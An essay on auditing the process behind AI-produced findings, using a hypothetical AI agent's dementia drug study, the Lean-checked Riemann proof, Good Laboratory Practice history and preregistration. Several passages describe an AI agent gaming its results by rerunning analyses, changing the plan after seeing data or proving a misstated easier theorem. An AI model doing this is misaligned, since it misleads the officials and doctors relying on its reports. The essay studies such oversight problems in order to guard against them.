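# Auditing the process that produced an AI finding instead of the finding itself

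## Vouching for how a finding was made

In a process audit, an examiner reviews how someone produced a finding (the plan, the origin of the data, the records of the work and the checks along the way) without testing the finding itself. Such audits are older than AI, and Good Laboratory Practice, the quality system for non-clinical safety studies, depends on them. They have a new use now that AI systems carry out whole studies. Here, a finding is a conclusion that an AI system reports after gathering or analysing evidence. Some people must decide whether to vouch for findings that they can neither derive again nor test.

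*Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues, 2026), a roadmap published by Oak Ridge National Laboratory, describes the general difficulty: "Producing a candidate discovery is no longer the hard part. Verifying it is." It gives the example of a widely cited result in automated materials discovery. According to a correction published later, the "novel" compounds were new to the prediction software but not necessarily to science. The correction also removed one compound that had leaked in from the training data.

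### The official and the dementia finding

Suppose a health agency gives an AI agent, a program built on a language model that plans and carries out tasks by itself, access to the insurance records of several million people. The agent compares the later insurance claims of people who started one blood-pressure drug with those of people who started another, and reports that the first drug lowers the risk of dementia. A health official must decide whether to endorse the report. The official is the signatory, the person or body that formally endorses a finding, and doctors may change what they prescribe if the official signs.

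The official probably could not settle the matter by reading the report carefully, and work on real systems of this type shows why. *VirtualTrialHarness* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that turn a study plan into a treatment comparison drawn from hospital records. The Mayo Clinic team built artificial databases for which they knew the correct output. In the largest, with 1,024 tables, each system worked through 24 study plans twice and had to deliver five linked products, including the list of patients and the counts of who qualified. After one round of clarification, programs from an adapted version of HealthFlow, an earlier system, ran successfully in 41 of 48 attempts, but all five products were right in only one. Programs from an adapted version of another system, EmulatRx, ran in 23 attempts and never got all five right. The team's own system ran in 46 and got all five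 right in 44, so the gap is not inevitable, but a successful run is still weak evidence that a program did the right thing.

Many of those failures were crude. In 43 of the successful runs by the two adapted systems, the program returned an empty patient group when the correct group had people in it. An official might notice a study with no patients, but would find it much harder to notice one that took its treatments from the wrong table or counted time from the wrong date, because the query still runs and returns plausible numbers. Li and colleagues could catch such errors because they had an answer key, which the official does not have.

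Even if the code is flawless, confounding could make the finding wrong. Doctors may steer frail patients towards the second drug, and frail patients may develop dementia more often anyway, in which case the first drug would look protective while doing nothing. The report can list the adjustments the agent made for confounding, but the list does not show that they were enough. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) reach the same view of clinical claims in general in *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey of AI systems that do research. They argue that, by reading the justification, a reader can confirm only that the cited evidence exists and that the inference is not obviously fallacious.

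### Three grounds for signing

So the official needs a reason to sign other than having followed the argument. That reason could be a direct check of the finding, the system's track record, or an audit of the process that produced the finding.

The obvious direct check on the finding itself is a randomised trial, which assigns drugs by chance so that frail patients end up in both groups in roughly equal numbers. A trial requires money, willing patients and, for a disease as slow as dementia, years, so the official will usually have to decide before it finishes. *Integrating RCTs, RWD, and AI/ML* (2025) draws on RCT-DUPLICATE, a project that imitated drug trials using insurance claims and registered every protocol before the analysis. The project judged whether each imitation had worked by comparing it with the original trial. Where no trial exists, the paper therefore classes such results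 as hypotheses for confirmation, even when the researchers registered a protocol and ran tests designed to expose errors.

A track record consists of earlier conclusions by the same system, set against answers that other people had established. *TrialCalibre* (2026) describes a scheme for building one, called BenchExCal. Researchers first use a database to imitate a completed trial of a drug and measure how far their result diverges from the trial's. They then imitate a hypothetical trial of the same drug for a new use, and correct the result in the light of that divergence. The official could ask for something similar: have the agent estimate the blood-pressure drug's effect on strokes, say, if a trial has already measured it, and see how close it comes. (Known-answer tests, in which the tester knows the true answer and the system does not, produce such cases on purpose.)

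This ground fails when the system is new, when its developer has just changed the underlying model, or when nobody has settled any question of the relevant kind. It also has a limit that more cases do not remove, which Ding and colleagues explain for the confidence scores that scientific models attach to their predictions. A high score means that predictions in similar cases were often right, but a reviewer may be unable to tell whether the case at hand is similar enough. For example, most strokes bring people to hospital and leave a dated claim, while dementia develops gradually and many people who have it have no diagnosis on file. An agent could be excellent on strokes and poor on dementia, for reasons that its stroke results would never reveal.

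A process audit is attractive because it needs neither a trial nor an answer key. The auditor does need access to records: the protocol (the written plan of a study, fixed before the work starts), documents that show where the data came from, and a log (the time-ordered record of what the AI system did). Often the audit is impossible because nobody kept these records or the developer won't share them. Ding and colleagues examined 24 working research systems, most of them in computing, and found that developers had released the code for 83% of them. For only 38% had they released the execution traces or the random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices) that another person needs to repeat a run. An auditor can't tell from the code alone what the system did in a particular run, or how many other analyses it tried first.

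### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

In mathematics, a direct check can be so good that the other two grounds hardly matter. The number theorist Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's AI, Claude, to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis and made it public on 20 November 2026. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. It states that all the points where this function equals zero, apart from a well-understood "trivial" family, lie on a single line in the complex plane. Alpöge released the proof only as code in Lean, a language for formal proofs. Maier (2026) remarked in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* that no paper came with it.

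*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has passed an exhaustive check down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. In Lean, a program called the kernel tests each step against the rules and rejects the proof if any step fails. Because the file contains the whole argument, it doesn't matter whether the proof came from insight or an AI system stumbled on it after a million bad guesses.

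Confirming the proof took about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain Lean and its shared library of mathematics, certified it on 21 November in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). By then, dozens of people had compiled all 17 million lines, and several independently written checkers had accepted the result. Using several checkers was a sensible precaution because Lean's own kernel had been found to have a logical bug earlier in the year. One checker took under four minutes on a large machine, according to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

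Sutherland ran these checks with Claude Code, a programming agent made by Anthropic, the company whose work is under examination. That would be awkward if the audit rested on Sutherland's word, but it matters very little here because Sutherland published the files and commands, so anyone can rerun the checks without Claude Code.

Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), a 265-page draft guide for human readers, was posted two days after the release. It reduced the theorem to thirteen hypotheses and proved none of them outright, so mathematicians had a certified theorem well before this guide could take them through the argument.

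People still had to inspect two things, the first of which was the statement. As the Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains, Lean can establish that somebody has proved a statement, but not that the statement is the one people had in mind. In Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis, if zeta is zero at a number *s*, and *s* is neither a negative even integer nor 1, then the real part of *s* is ½. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, recount that Loeffler's first announced version did not exclude 1. Zeta has no value at 1, but functions in Lean need a value everywhere, so the construction produced an arbitrary one, and nobody had worked out what it was. If it had been zero, the formal "Riemann hypothesis" would have been trivially false. Two colleagues spotted the omission, which did no harm because the value turned out to be about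 −0.98. Loeffler and Stoll warn, though, that an AI system could exploit this sort of mistake to prove a much easier statement that only resembles the famous one.

A mismatch can also be innocent. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, 290 of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, reports that about 38 of the 290 code files do not state the main theorem of the paper they accompany. OpenAI had never claimed that they did, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with checked code could easily have assumed it.

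Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* puts the reading required for the Riemann proof at roughly twenty lines, on top of Mathlib definitions that experts had already vetted. Other problems require far more reading. Xena cites a formal statement of the Hodge conjecture that relies on over 10,000 lines of new definitions.

The axioms, which Lean accepts without proof, also needed inspection because any author can add one. A file that assumed the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom could "prove" it in a single line. Rubinstein confirmed that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. Roughly, these let one treat statements that imply each other as equal, pick an element from any nonempty collection, and merge objects that a given relation links.

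### Findings about the world

A proof contains all of its own evidence, but the dementia finding is about what happens in people's brains, which can't be read from any file. With a formal proof that the agent's statistical code computes the correct quantity, the official would still not know whether the insurer's diagnosis codes identify people with dementia, or whether the two groups were alike to begin with.

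Ding and colleagues arrange the available checks on a ladder of eight rungs. The proof assistant, whose acceptance entails truth, is at the top. Tests that run a program against known data are below it, followed by physical instruments and simulators. An AI model's opinion of its own work is at the bottom. Some empirical findings sit fairly high. For example, if a robotic laboratory reports that a film conducts well, measuring it with a meter settles the question. Causal claims from old records sit low. One study can occupy several rungs at once, and they warn that its best-checked part tends to make the rest seem better supported than it is. In a drug study, a reviewer can easily confirm that the agent's program ran and, with some work, how many patients were in each group, but neither fact shows that the drug caused the difference between the groups.

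Repeating the work helps, but how much depends on what is repeated. Reproduction means obtaining the same result from the same data and code, while replication means obtaining a consistent result from new data. When dozens of people compiled the Riemann proof and obtained the same exported file, they were reproducing it, and because the checkers could test every step of that file, they could also check the proof directly. Reproducing the drug result doesn't allow such a check. If a second team reruns the agent's code on the same insurance claims and gets the same figure, the official learns that the figure came from that code and those claims, including any mistakes in either. A replication in another insurer's records does test the finding directly, and it guards against luck and the quirks of one database. It is still much weaker than a trial, because if doctors everywhere steer frail patients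 away from the drug, the second database will show the same false benefit as the first.

### Record, protocol, method, conclusion

"The study was sound" can mean four different things, and an official who signs should know which of them the evidence supports.

| Property | What it means for the dementia study |
|---|---|
| Honest record | The log and the report show what the agent actually did, including failed runs and changes of plan. |
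| Followed protocol | The agent did what the plan required, with the patients, dates and outcome that the plan named. |
| Suitable method | The planned comparison was capable of separating the drug's effect from other differences between the groups. |
| True conclusion | The drug lowers the risk of dementia. |

A log can accurately record that an agent broke the protocol. For example, the protocol might count time from when the patient first collects the drug, while the log shows that the agent counted from when the doctor wrote the prescription.

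An agent can follow a protocol exactly and record every step even when the protocol's method is unsuitable. Suppose the plan had compared users of the drug with non-users, followed everyone from their first diagnosis of high blood pressure, and counted as a user anyone who began the drug at any time before developing dementia. A patient who began the drug in year three would always add three dementia-free years to the drug group, because anyone who developed dementia in those years without having begun the drug would count as a non-user. The drug would therefore look protective even if it had no effect.

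A suitable method can still produce a false conclusion by chance. At the usual threshold for statistical significance, a well-designed comparison of two drugs that do not differ will show a significant difference about one time in twenty. Conversely, an agent that faked its log and ignored its plan might report something true, because the drug's effect on the brain does not depend on how the agent behaved.

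An auditor who has the protocol, the data and the logs can test whether the record is accurate and whether the agent followed the plan. Judging the method also requires knowing how doctors prescribe blood-pressure drugs and how insurers code dementia.

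## Good Laboratory Practice: certifying a study without judging its conclusion

Regulators of drugs and pesticides have long treated a study's record and the truth of its conclusion as separate matters. Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) covers the safety tests on animals, cells and crops that a company submits before it can sell a product. The blood-pressure drug in the dementia example would have gone through such tests before any doctor prescribed it. A regulator who receives a two-year rat study could order another one, but that would take two more years and more rats, so the regulator mostly checks whether the laboratory did the first study properly.

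### Industrial Bio-Test

Good Laboratory Practice (GLP) came out of a scandal at Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories (IBT), a private company in Illinois that at its height performed more than a third of all toxicology testing in the United States. In 1976 Adrian Gross, an investigator at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), read an IBT study of the painkiller naproxen and thought it looked unrealistic. Gross went to the laboratory and obtained the raw data, where an unfamiliar abbreviation, "TBD/TDA", appeared repeatedly. It meant that an animal's body had decomposed too badly for a pathologist to learn anything about tumours from its tissue.

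Philip Smith, a former assistant toxicologist there, later testified that wild rats got into the rooms and chewed the feet of the caged ones. Smith also described watching a manager make up body weights for periods when nobody had weighed the animals. Caretakers reported that dead animals were replaced with live ones without any record. The finished reports still looked rigorous. In October 1983 a federal court in Chicago convicted three former IBT officials of mail fraud and making false statements to the government. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA, 1983) announced the verdict when it issued its own GLP rules eleven days later.

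Cook reports in *Good Laboratory Practice versus CLIA*, an undated essay for clinical laboratories, that FDA staff audited 867 IBT studies and found 618 (71%) invalid because of discrepancies between the conduct of the study and the data. These numbers are often quoted, but Cook gives no source for them. EPA made a separate count for pesticides. According to *IBT ↔ Frawley Overlap*, unsigned research notes on EPA's 1983 summary of its review, EPA covered 801 studies on 140 pesticides and found 594 (74%) invalid and 131 (16%) valid. The two counts are easy to confuse because the percentages of invalid studies are so close.

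Neither count is a fraud rate for the whole company. IBT performed about 22,000 toxicology studies in 25 years, according to The Amicus Journal (1983), an environmental magazine, so each agency looked at about 4% of them, and neither chose its sample at random. The word "invalid" also covered more than fraud. EPA's validation review checked whether the raw data supported the final report, but EPA also treated a study as invalid if the manufacturer had chosen not to audit it. From April 1982, it did not review a study if the manufacturer named a replacement and agreed to call the old one invalid. The 594 therefore probably include studies that nobody examined closely. The counts show how many conclusions had lost their support, but not how many were false.

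The FDA proposed its GLP rules in 1976 and finalized them in 1978. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, adopted an international version in 1981 so that differing national rules would not obstruct trade in chemicals.

### One study from plan to archive

The OECD revised its principles in 1997, and the revised text appears in its *Council Decision Amending Annex II to the Council Decision* (1998). Suppose a laboratory working under these principles will feed the blood-pressure drug to rats at three doses for two years to see whether they develop tumours. The sponsor, the company that makes the drug, commissions the study and will submit it to regulators.

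The laboratory's management first appoints a study director, one named person with suitable training who controls the study and is responsible for all of it. A principal investigator can run work done at another site, but the director cannot hand over responsibility for the whole study.

The director then approves the study plan, GLP's name for the protocol. It sets out the purpose of the study, the strain and number of rats, the doses, the reason for giving the drug in food, the timetable, the measurements and any statistical methods. The study officially starts on the day the director signs the plan. Quality assurance staff check that the plan contains the information GLP requires, such as the dose levels, but GLP does not require them to judge whether those levels are well chosen.

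Standard operating procedures cover the routine work that a plan does not spell out, such as labelling the drug, calibrating the scales and backing up the computers. The OECD's list of suggested topics includes what to do with animals that staff find dead, which IBT had mishandled. The laboratory must also know the purity and stability of each batch of the drug and, in a long study like this one, keep a sample of it. Since the sponsor supplies the drug, the sponsor and the laboratory must agree on how to verify that it is the right substance.

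When the measurements start, a technician weighs a rat, immediately writes down 412 grams, and initials and dates the entry. If the technician later notices that the scale had read 421, they must add the correct figure with a reason, the date and their initials, and keep the old figure legible. Both entries are part of the raw data, which consists of the original records of what people observed and did, or verified copies of those records.

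Some things will go wrong over two years. If a technician forgets a weekly weighing, that is a deviation, which the OECD defines as an unintended departure from the plan. Someone has to describe and explain it, and the director has to assess whether it harmed the study. If the director decides in month ten to add a blood test, that is an amendment, an intended change to the plan. A laboratory can make such a change and stay compliant, but the amendment needs a justification and the director's dated signature.

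Quality assurance staff carry out inspections during the work. They may inspect a particular study, the facility in general, or a process that many studies share. They must not take part in a study they inspect, which keeps them independent of it. They are still not independent of the laboratory, because its management appoints them and they answer to management. They report their findings in writing to management and the study director, and they compare the final report with the raw data.

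The final report contains the results, the calculations, a discussion and, "where appropriate, conclusions". Afterwards the plan, the raw data, the report, the samples and the preserved tissue go into an archive that only authorised people may enter. If the laboratory closes and has no legal successor, the archive goes to the sponsor. Years later, a sceptic can, at least in principle, examine the tumours on the slides again.

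### What the two signatures assert

Two signed statements go out with the report. In the first, the study director signs and dates an "acceptance of responsibility for the validity of the data" and states how far the study complied with GLP. A director can properly sign for a study that broke the rules in places if the statement admits it. Accepting responsibility is closer to making a commitment than to stating a fact, and the signature identifies who must answer if the data turn out to be bad. OECD does not define "validity".

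The quality assurance statement is narrower. It lists the types of inspection, their dates, the phases of the study inspected, and the dates on which staff reported the results to management and the study director. It also confirms that the final report reflects the raw data. It need not include the inspections' findings, and a regulator may not learn them from another document either. In its *Good Laboratory Practice Regulations Management Briefings* (1979), FDA told laboratories that its investigators would not routinely have access to the results of these internal inspections. An argument for that rule is that staff may write more candidly if the regulator won't read their findings, but it leaves outsiders knowing little more than what staff inspected and when.

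Neither statement means that the rat was a suitable animal, that the doses were high enough to reveal a problem, or that the drug is safe. Both could be accurate even if the drug causes tumours in people but not in rats.

In 1975 IBT's president, Joseph Calandra, sent the chemical company Monsanto a draft report that described one of Monsanto's products as "slightly tumorigenic". Monsanto asked for "does not appear to be carcinogenic" instead, and Calandra made the change. GLP did not exist yet, and IBT's data were unreliable anyway. But even if the tumour counts had been accurate, a quality assurance officer checking the report under GLP would have found that its table matched the raw data, whichever phrase appeared above it. A good officer might have objected to the wording, but the signed statement would not have recorded the objection.

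GLP does not need to assess a study's method because other people are supposed to judge it. The study plan must name the test guideline or other method the laboratory will use, and the OECD publishes guidelines that experts from its member countries have agreed on. Scientists at the regulator then review the study itself. At EPA, the office that reviews studies is separate from the one that inspects laboratories. Critics, most prominently in the dispute over the plastics chemical bisphenol A, object that regulators end up treating GLP compliance as evidence of a good method.

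### Relying on another country's inspectors

Under the OECD's system of mutual acceptance of data, a regulator in one participating country accepts safety data from another if the laboratory followed OECD guidelines and GLP. This avoids repeating the same rat study in each country. *Pesticide Safety* (2014), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, says that for the system to work across borders, the country where the study took place must have an active GLP monitoring programme, and that programme must have inspected the laboratory. As of August 2012, 31 member countries and five others participated, and they took turns evaluating one another's programmes. Participants share data but may draw their own conclusions, so two regulators can reach opposite decisions about a chemical from the same tumour counts.

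A Dutch regulator who accepts an American rat study thus relies on American inspectors. Those inspectors rely on a sample of the laboratory's records and on its quality assurance staff. The quality assurance staff watched some phases of the study, but only the technicians saw the rats every day.

In fiscal years 2009 to 2013, EPA inspected only 51 to 80 laboratories a year, out of about 1,400 that had conducted pesticide studies for submission to the agency. At the average rate of 69 a year, inspecting all of them once would take about 20 years. EPA's software gave priority to laboratories with many studies, bad past results or a long time since the last inspection, but GAO found that some of the data behind this ranking were wrong or missing. The number of inspectors fell from eight to four over the period, while companies submitted 7,000 to 10,000 studies a year.

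An inspection covers only a small part of a laboratory's work. The inspector gives ten days' notice, audits some of the studies that EPA has already received, and looks at one or two current or recent studies on site. Inspectors are also supposed to verify that the laboratory's data support the study's conclusions, which goes further than the quality assurance statement. But most inspections happened after EPA had decided whether to register the pesticide. Officials told GAO that in five years they had not denied or revoked any registration because of an inspection, though they had sometimes required a company to repeat a study.

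Unlike EPA, FDA aimed to inspect each laboratory about every two years, and an OECD official told GAO that most countries in the system did the same. American laboratories complained about getting too few inspections, because foreign regulators and clients wanted proof of compliance that only a government inspection could provide. Between 2005 and 2012, EPA and FDA carried out 170 inspections at 37 laboratories that both agencies inspected, often without knowing each other's plans.

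### Fraud in laboratories with GLP: Craven and LPT Hamburg

Craven Laboratories, in Texas, measured pesticide residues while GLP rules were fully in force. EPA announced in 1991 that it was investigating the company for falsifying data, and by 1994 its president and fourteen former employees had been convicted. Prosecutors had also charged the head of the quality assurance unit. Monsanto, one of Craven's customers, has stated that an industry task force noticed the irregularities before EPA did. Internal inspectors are good protection against a careless technician but poor protection when the owner wants the data falsified and the inspectors go along with it.

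The case of LPT, a GLP-certified contract laboratory in and near Hamburg, is less clear-cut. In October 2019 the campaign groups SOKO Tierschutz and Cruelty Free International published an undercover worker's footage of dogs and monkeys in very poor conditions at one of its sites. Former employees later alleged that staff had replaced dead animals with living ones and changed unwelcome results, and campaigners reported that tumours had been changed to "inflammation" in the records.

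In early 2020 the local authorities withdrew LPT's permission to keep animals, and the site in the footage closed. Hamburg let the company resume animal tests at its main site later that year. The permission falls under animal-welfare law, so losing it does not establish that any particular study was false, and the public evidence about the treatment of the animals is much stronger than the evidence about the data. Campaigners then counted 24 LPT studies among those that companies had submitted to the European Union in support of the weedkiller glyphosate. They could not show that any of the 24 was false, but they complained that a GLP certificate could not rule it out.

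They had a point that applies beyond this one laboratory. If a technician swaps a dead monkey for a live one and records the live one's weight, every later document will match that entry. The report will reflect the raw data, and the quality assurance statement will be accurate. Someone can catch the swap only by being in the room, identifying the animal from its tissue, or hearing about it from a colleague.

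European law provides for a stronger check than an audit. Under a 2019 regulation that has applied since March 2021, the European Commission can ask the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which assesses pesticides and food additives, to commission "verification studies" where there is serious controversy or conflicting results. These studies test the finding directly, and the law reserves them for exceptional cases. The regulation also provided for Commission experts to visit member states and assess whether laboratories there were applying the required standards.

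### Whether audits become rituals

In *The Audit Society* (1997), Michael Power, a professor of accounting at the London School of Economics, examined the spread of auditing from company accounts to British hospitals, universities and public services. Auditors can rarely check the work itself, because there is too much of it or they lack the expertise, so they check whether the organisation has a system for checking its own work. Organisations respond by producing whatever such an auditor can inspect. Over time, their paperwork stops reflecting the real work, or they change the work to make it easier to document. Audits reassure outsiders, and the usual response to a scandal is more auditing, but nobody has a good way of measuring whether audits make hospitals better.

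The quality assurance statement, with its list of inspection dates, fits this description uncomfortably well, and GLP did begin with a scandal that led to a new system of audits.

The best reply to Power is evidence that audits can change behavior. In *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), the economist Benjamin Olken described an experiment in more than 600 Indonesian villages that were building roads with public money. Some villages were told in advance that government auditors would certainly examine their project, while the others faced the usual chance of about 4%. Engineers later dug samples out of the finished roads to estimate what the materials had actually cost. The certainty of an audit cut missing spending by about eight percentage points. The usual 4% chance is close to the share of laboratories that EPA was inspecting each year, so the experiment gives some reason to think that more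 inspections would change how laboratories behave. But stealing money meant for road materials is a simpler offence than distorting a pathology report, and a good deal of money went missing even in the audited villages.

Gross's visit to IBT is also evidence against Power, though it suggests where Power is right. Gross read the raw data and asked what an abbreviation meant, rather than asking whether IBT had a quality system. Power's criticism applies most to audits that stop at the system of controls, and much less to an auditor who traces a number in the report back to an animal. GLP contains both types of audit, so a signatory who receives a clean certificate should want to know which one took place.

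### An AI agent in the laboratory's roles

The dementia study falls outside GLP, which covers experiments on a substance, not studies of patients' insurance records. The OECD's 1997 text also has no provision for AI beyond its general rule that laboratories must validate their computerised systems. Regulators of drug manufacturing, which has a related set of rules, have been more specific. A draft annex that the European Commission published in July 2025 would have barred language models from critical tasks and, for other tasks, made qualified people responsible for checking that the models' output was fit for use.

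Still, the GLP roles are a useful list of jobs that somebody has to do. The table applies each one to the study in which an agent compares two blood-pressure drugs.

| GLP role or record | Closest match in the dementia study | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | The health agency that commissioned the study | The agency may also be the body that endorses the result. |
| Management | Whoever provides the computers, the data access and the staff | The AI developer controls the model and may change it without asking. |
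| Study director | A named analyst at the agency | The analyst may not control, or even follow, what the agent does. |
| Study personnel | The agent | An agent cannot be held responsible for the quality of its data. |
| Standard operating procedures | Standing instructions, approved code, limits on access | The agent may interpret an instruction differently from one run to the next. |
| Raw data | The insurance claims and the agent's log | Doctors and billing clerks made the claims, for other purposes and outside the study. |
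| Quality assurance | A reviewer who took no part in the study | If the reviewer is another copy of the same model, it may share the agent's mistakes. |
| Archive | The plan, the data as they stood, the code and the log | The developer may retire the model, and the agency has no copy. |

When an agent runs a study, the hardest role to fill is the study director. GLP deliberately gives one person both control of the study and responsibility for it. The agent makes most of the decisions, such as which diagnosis codes count as dementia or what to do with patients who switch drugs. But it cannot accept responsibility in the sense that the signature requires, so if it signed the report, nobody would have taken responsibility for the study. By contrast, a court could convict IBT's managers, and a regulator can disqualify a laboratory.

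The official is also a poor choice, because the official decides whether to endorse the report, much as a regulator decides whether to rely on a rat study, and should not judge work they directed. The developer of the model knows a lot about the model but probably very little about this study. That leaves the analyst who wrote or approved the plan and started the agent. An analyst who first sees the study when the report is finished can do little more than sign it. To do the job the title describes, the analyst would need the power to stop the run, enough time to read about the agent's departures from the plan while they can still be corrected, and enough knowledge of dementia and insurance data to judge whether those departures matter.

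GLP's distinction between deviations and amendments carries over quite well, and it shows where the analyst has to step in. If a query fails and the agent loses a month of claims, that is a deviation, and the agent can record it and carry on until the analyst has assessed the damage. If the agent finds few dementia diagnoses and decides to count prescriptions for dementia drugs as well, that is an intended change to the plan. It may be sensible, but under GLP it would need a justification and the director's signature. An agent can produce a fluent justification for almost any change in seconds, so the analyst's approval is a safeguard only if the agent has to wait for it.

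The agent also fits two of GLP's categories. As a computerised system, it needs validation, which means showing that it does what its users intend. As a member of staff, it would need a record of qualifications, training and experience, and the nearest equivalent is a record of the exact model version and its results on earlier tasks. Unlike a laboratory balance, which works the same way each time once it has passed its checks, an agent chooses how to do the task, so its users have to ask about its judgement as they would with a new technician. If the developer replaces the model halfway through, the study has in effect changed technicians, possibly without anyone at the agency noticing.

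Quality assurance might work better for an AI agent's study than for a laboratory's. Human inspectors see a few phases of a two-year study and have to trust the records for the rest. If the agent's log is complete, a reviewer can go through every command it ran, or have software do it. The reviewer's independence is harder to arrange. GLP requires only that quality assurance staff take no part in the study, and a second copy of the same model would meet that requirement. But if the first copy misread a diagnosis code because of something in its training, the second may well misread it the same way. People from one laboratory can share blind spots too, though usually less completely than two copies of one model.

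The archive matters most when someone raises doubts years later. For the dementia study, the equivalent of the preserved tissue would be the claims data exactly as the agent received them and a model that investigators can still run. If the agency rents the model over the internet, it can keep the data but usually not the model. After the developer withdraws that version, an investigator could still rerun the saved code on the saved claims, but could no longer ask the same agent the same question to see whether it makes the same choices.

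## Fixing the plan before the AI analyses the data

The study director signs the plan for a rat study before anyone has weighed a rat, so nobody can fit the plan to the weights. The dementia study lacks this protection because the insurer collected the claims years ago. An agent could compare the two drugs, find no difference, widen the definition of dementia, find a difference, and only then write the protocol. An auditor who compared that protocol with the report would find that the two matched.

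### How repeated attempts produce a false finding

Researchers usually call a difference significant when its p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two drugs have the same effect. A single test of two equivalent drugs therefore has a 5% chance of a false positive. If the agent runs twenty independent tests of equivalent drugs, the chance that none gives a false positive is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one is about 64%. If the agent reports only one false positive, the official sees a p-value below 0.05 and doesn't learn about the other nineteen tests.

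Tests on one set of claims are not independent, though. If the agent first counts dementia diagnoses and then counts diagnoses plus prescriptions for dementia drugs, most of the same patients appear in both counts, so a chance surplus of healthy people in one group improves both results. The chance of at least one false positive across twenty tests ranges from 5%, if the tests always agree, to 100%, if at most one can succeed at a time. A real study will be somewhere in between, and usually nobody can work out where. However much the tests overlap, twenty tests of equivalent drugs produce one false positive on average.

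The Bonferroni correction allows for the worst case by dividing the significance threshold by the number of tests, so an analyst who ran twenty tests with a threshold of 0.05 would need a p-value below 0.0025. The correction works however much the tests overlap, but only if the person applying it knows how many were run.

The number of attempts used to be easier to guess, because each one took up an analyst's time. In one finance project, 164 human teams tested six hypotheses about market quality, which took about 27 years of work. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, ran a similar exercise with 150 AI agents. It cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours, including two rounds of revision. At roughly $10 an agent, a health agency could run the dementia study a hundred times and report only one of the runs.

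### What the plan has to fix

A protocol guards against this by committing everyone to one analysis before they know which would succeed. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) offers a template for behavioural experiments with AI systems as participants, and much of it also suits a study with an AI system as the analyst. The table combines template entries of this kind with those that any drug comparison needs.

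| Item | What the dementia protocol might state | What an agent could do if it were left open |
|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis | People who start the first drug develop dementia less often than people who start the second. | Report an effect on strokes as if that had been the question. |
| Quantity to be estimated | The difference in the risk of a dementia diagnosis within five years of first collecting the drug. | Switch to three years because the gap is wider there. |
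| Exclusions | Anyone under 60, and anyone with an earlier dementia diagnosis. | Drop a region that weakens the result. |
| Statistical model | A named method, with a list of the patient characteristics it adjusts for. | Try different lists until one works. |
| Decision rule | The result supports the hypothesis only if the 95% confidence interval for the difference lies wholly below zero. | Accept success on any of several measures. |
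| Stopping rule | Use claims up to a stated date and analyse them once. | Add more months until the result is significant. |
| Number of runs | One, plus one restart if the program crashes, with both logs kept. | Run fifty times and keep the best. |
| Prompts | The full text of every instruction. | Reword the request after a disappointing answer. |
| Model version | The exact version, its settings and its limits on time and retries. | Change models and start again. |

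The prompts have to be verbatim because small changes in wording can alter what a model does. Vaccaro asks for the access date as well as the version, since a provider may change a model without changing its name.

The decision rule needs its own row because an agent's verdict can change even when its estimates barely do. *Do AI Coding Agents Homogenize Research?* (2026) had two agents, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, repeatedly test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. In one version, the prompt instructed them to choose, among defensible approaches, the result closest to the hypothesis. The estimates barely moved, but Claude Code's verdict on the hypothesis flipped. Codex counted the hypothesis as supported if either of two measures was significant in five of twenty runs, instead of one.

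To preregister a study, researchers upload the plan to a registry such as OSF Registries or AsPredicted, which stores a copy with the date and time. The researchers can't secretly edit that copy, so a reader can later compare it with the report. If an agency can't publish its prompts, it could publish a cryptographic hash of the file that contains them, a short code that would no longer match if anyone changed a character. Registered reports are stricter, because a journal reviews the plan and agrees to publish the study, whatever the result, before the researchers collect the data.

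Plans still change, and as under GLP, the researchers then explain each departure in the report, preferably alongside the result of the planned analysis. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) used a footnote in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* to explain why adding a model that their registration did not list could not affect their main test. In the dementia study, the log should also show whether the agent had already seen results for each drug when it departed from the plan. An otherwise harmless change, such as excluding patients with impossible birth dates, is suspicious if the agent made it after seeing those results.

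### What registration has done for human research

*It must be very hard to publish null results* (Briggs, Mellon and Arel-Bundock, 2026) examined about 100,000 articles from more than 150 political science journals. Among those that used statistics, fewer than 2% reported only null findings in their abstracts. A paper that tests several hypotheses is excluded from that 2% if it reports even one success, but it is still hard to believe that political scientists' hypotheses are right so often.

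In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared 152 ordinary psychology papers with 71 registered reports. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. The comparison was not randomised, and many of the registered reports were replications of earlier studies that may have been shakier than average. The journals' promise to publish whatever the result must also account for some of the gap. An agency that only registers its AI study gets the fixed plan without that promise, so it could still withhold a null result.

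Researchers often depart from registered plans without telling anyone. Aline Claesen and colleagues (2021) checked all 27 studies that carried a preregistration badge in *Psychological Science* between early 2015 and late 2017. Two followed their plans completely. Of the other 25, one disclosed every departure and nine disclosed none, and the departures mostly concerned sample size, exclusions and statistical analysis. Medicine has had registries for longer, but the problem is common there too. Ben Goldacre and colleagues (2019) compared 67 trials in five leading medical journals with their registered outcomes and found 58 with discrepancies serious enough to warrant a letter of correction.

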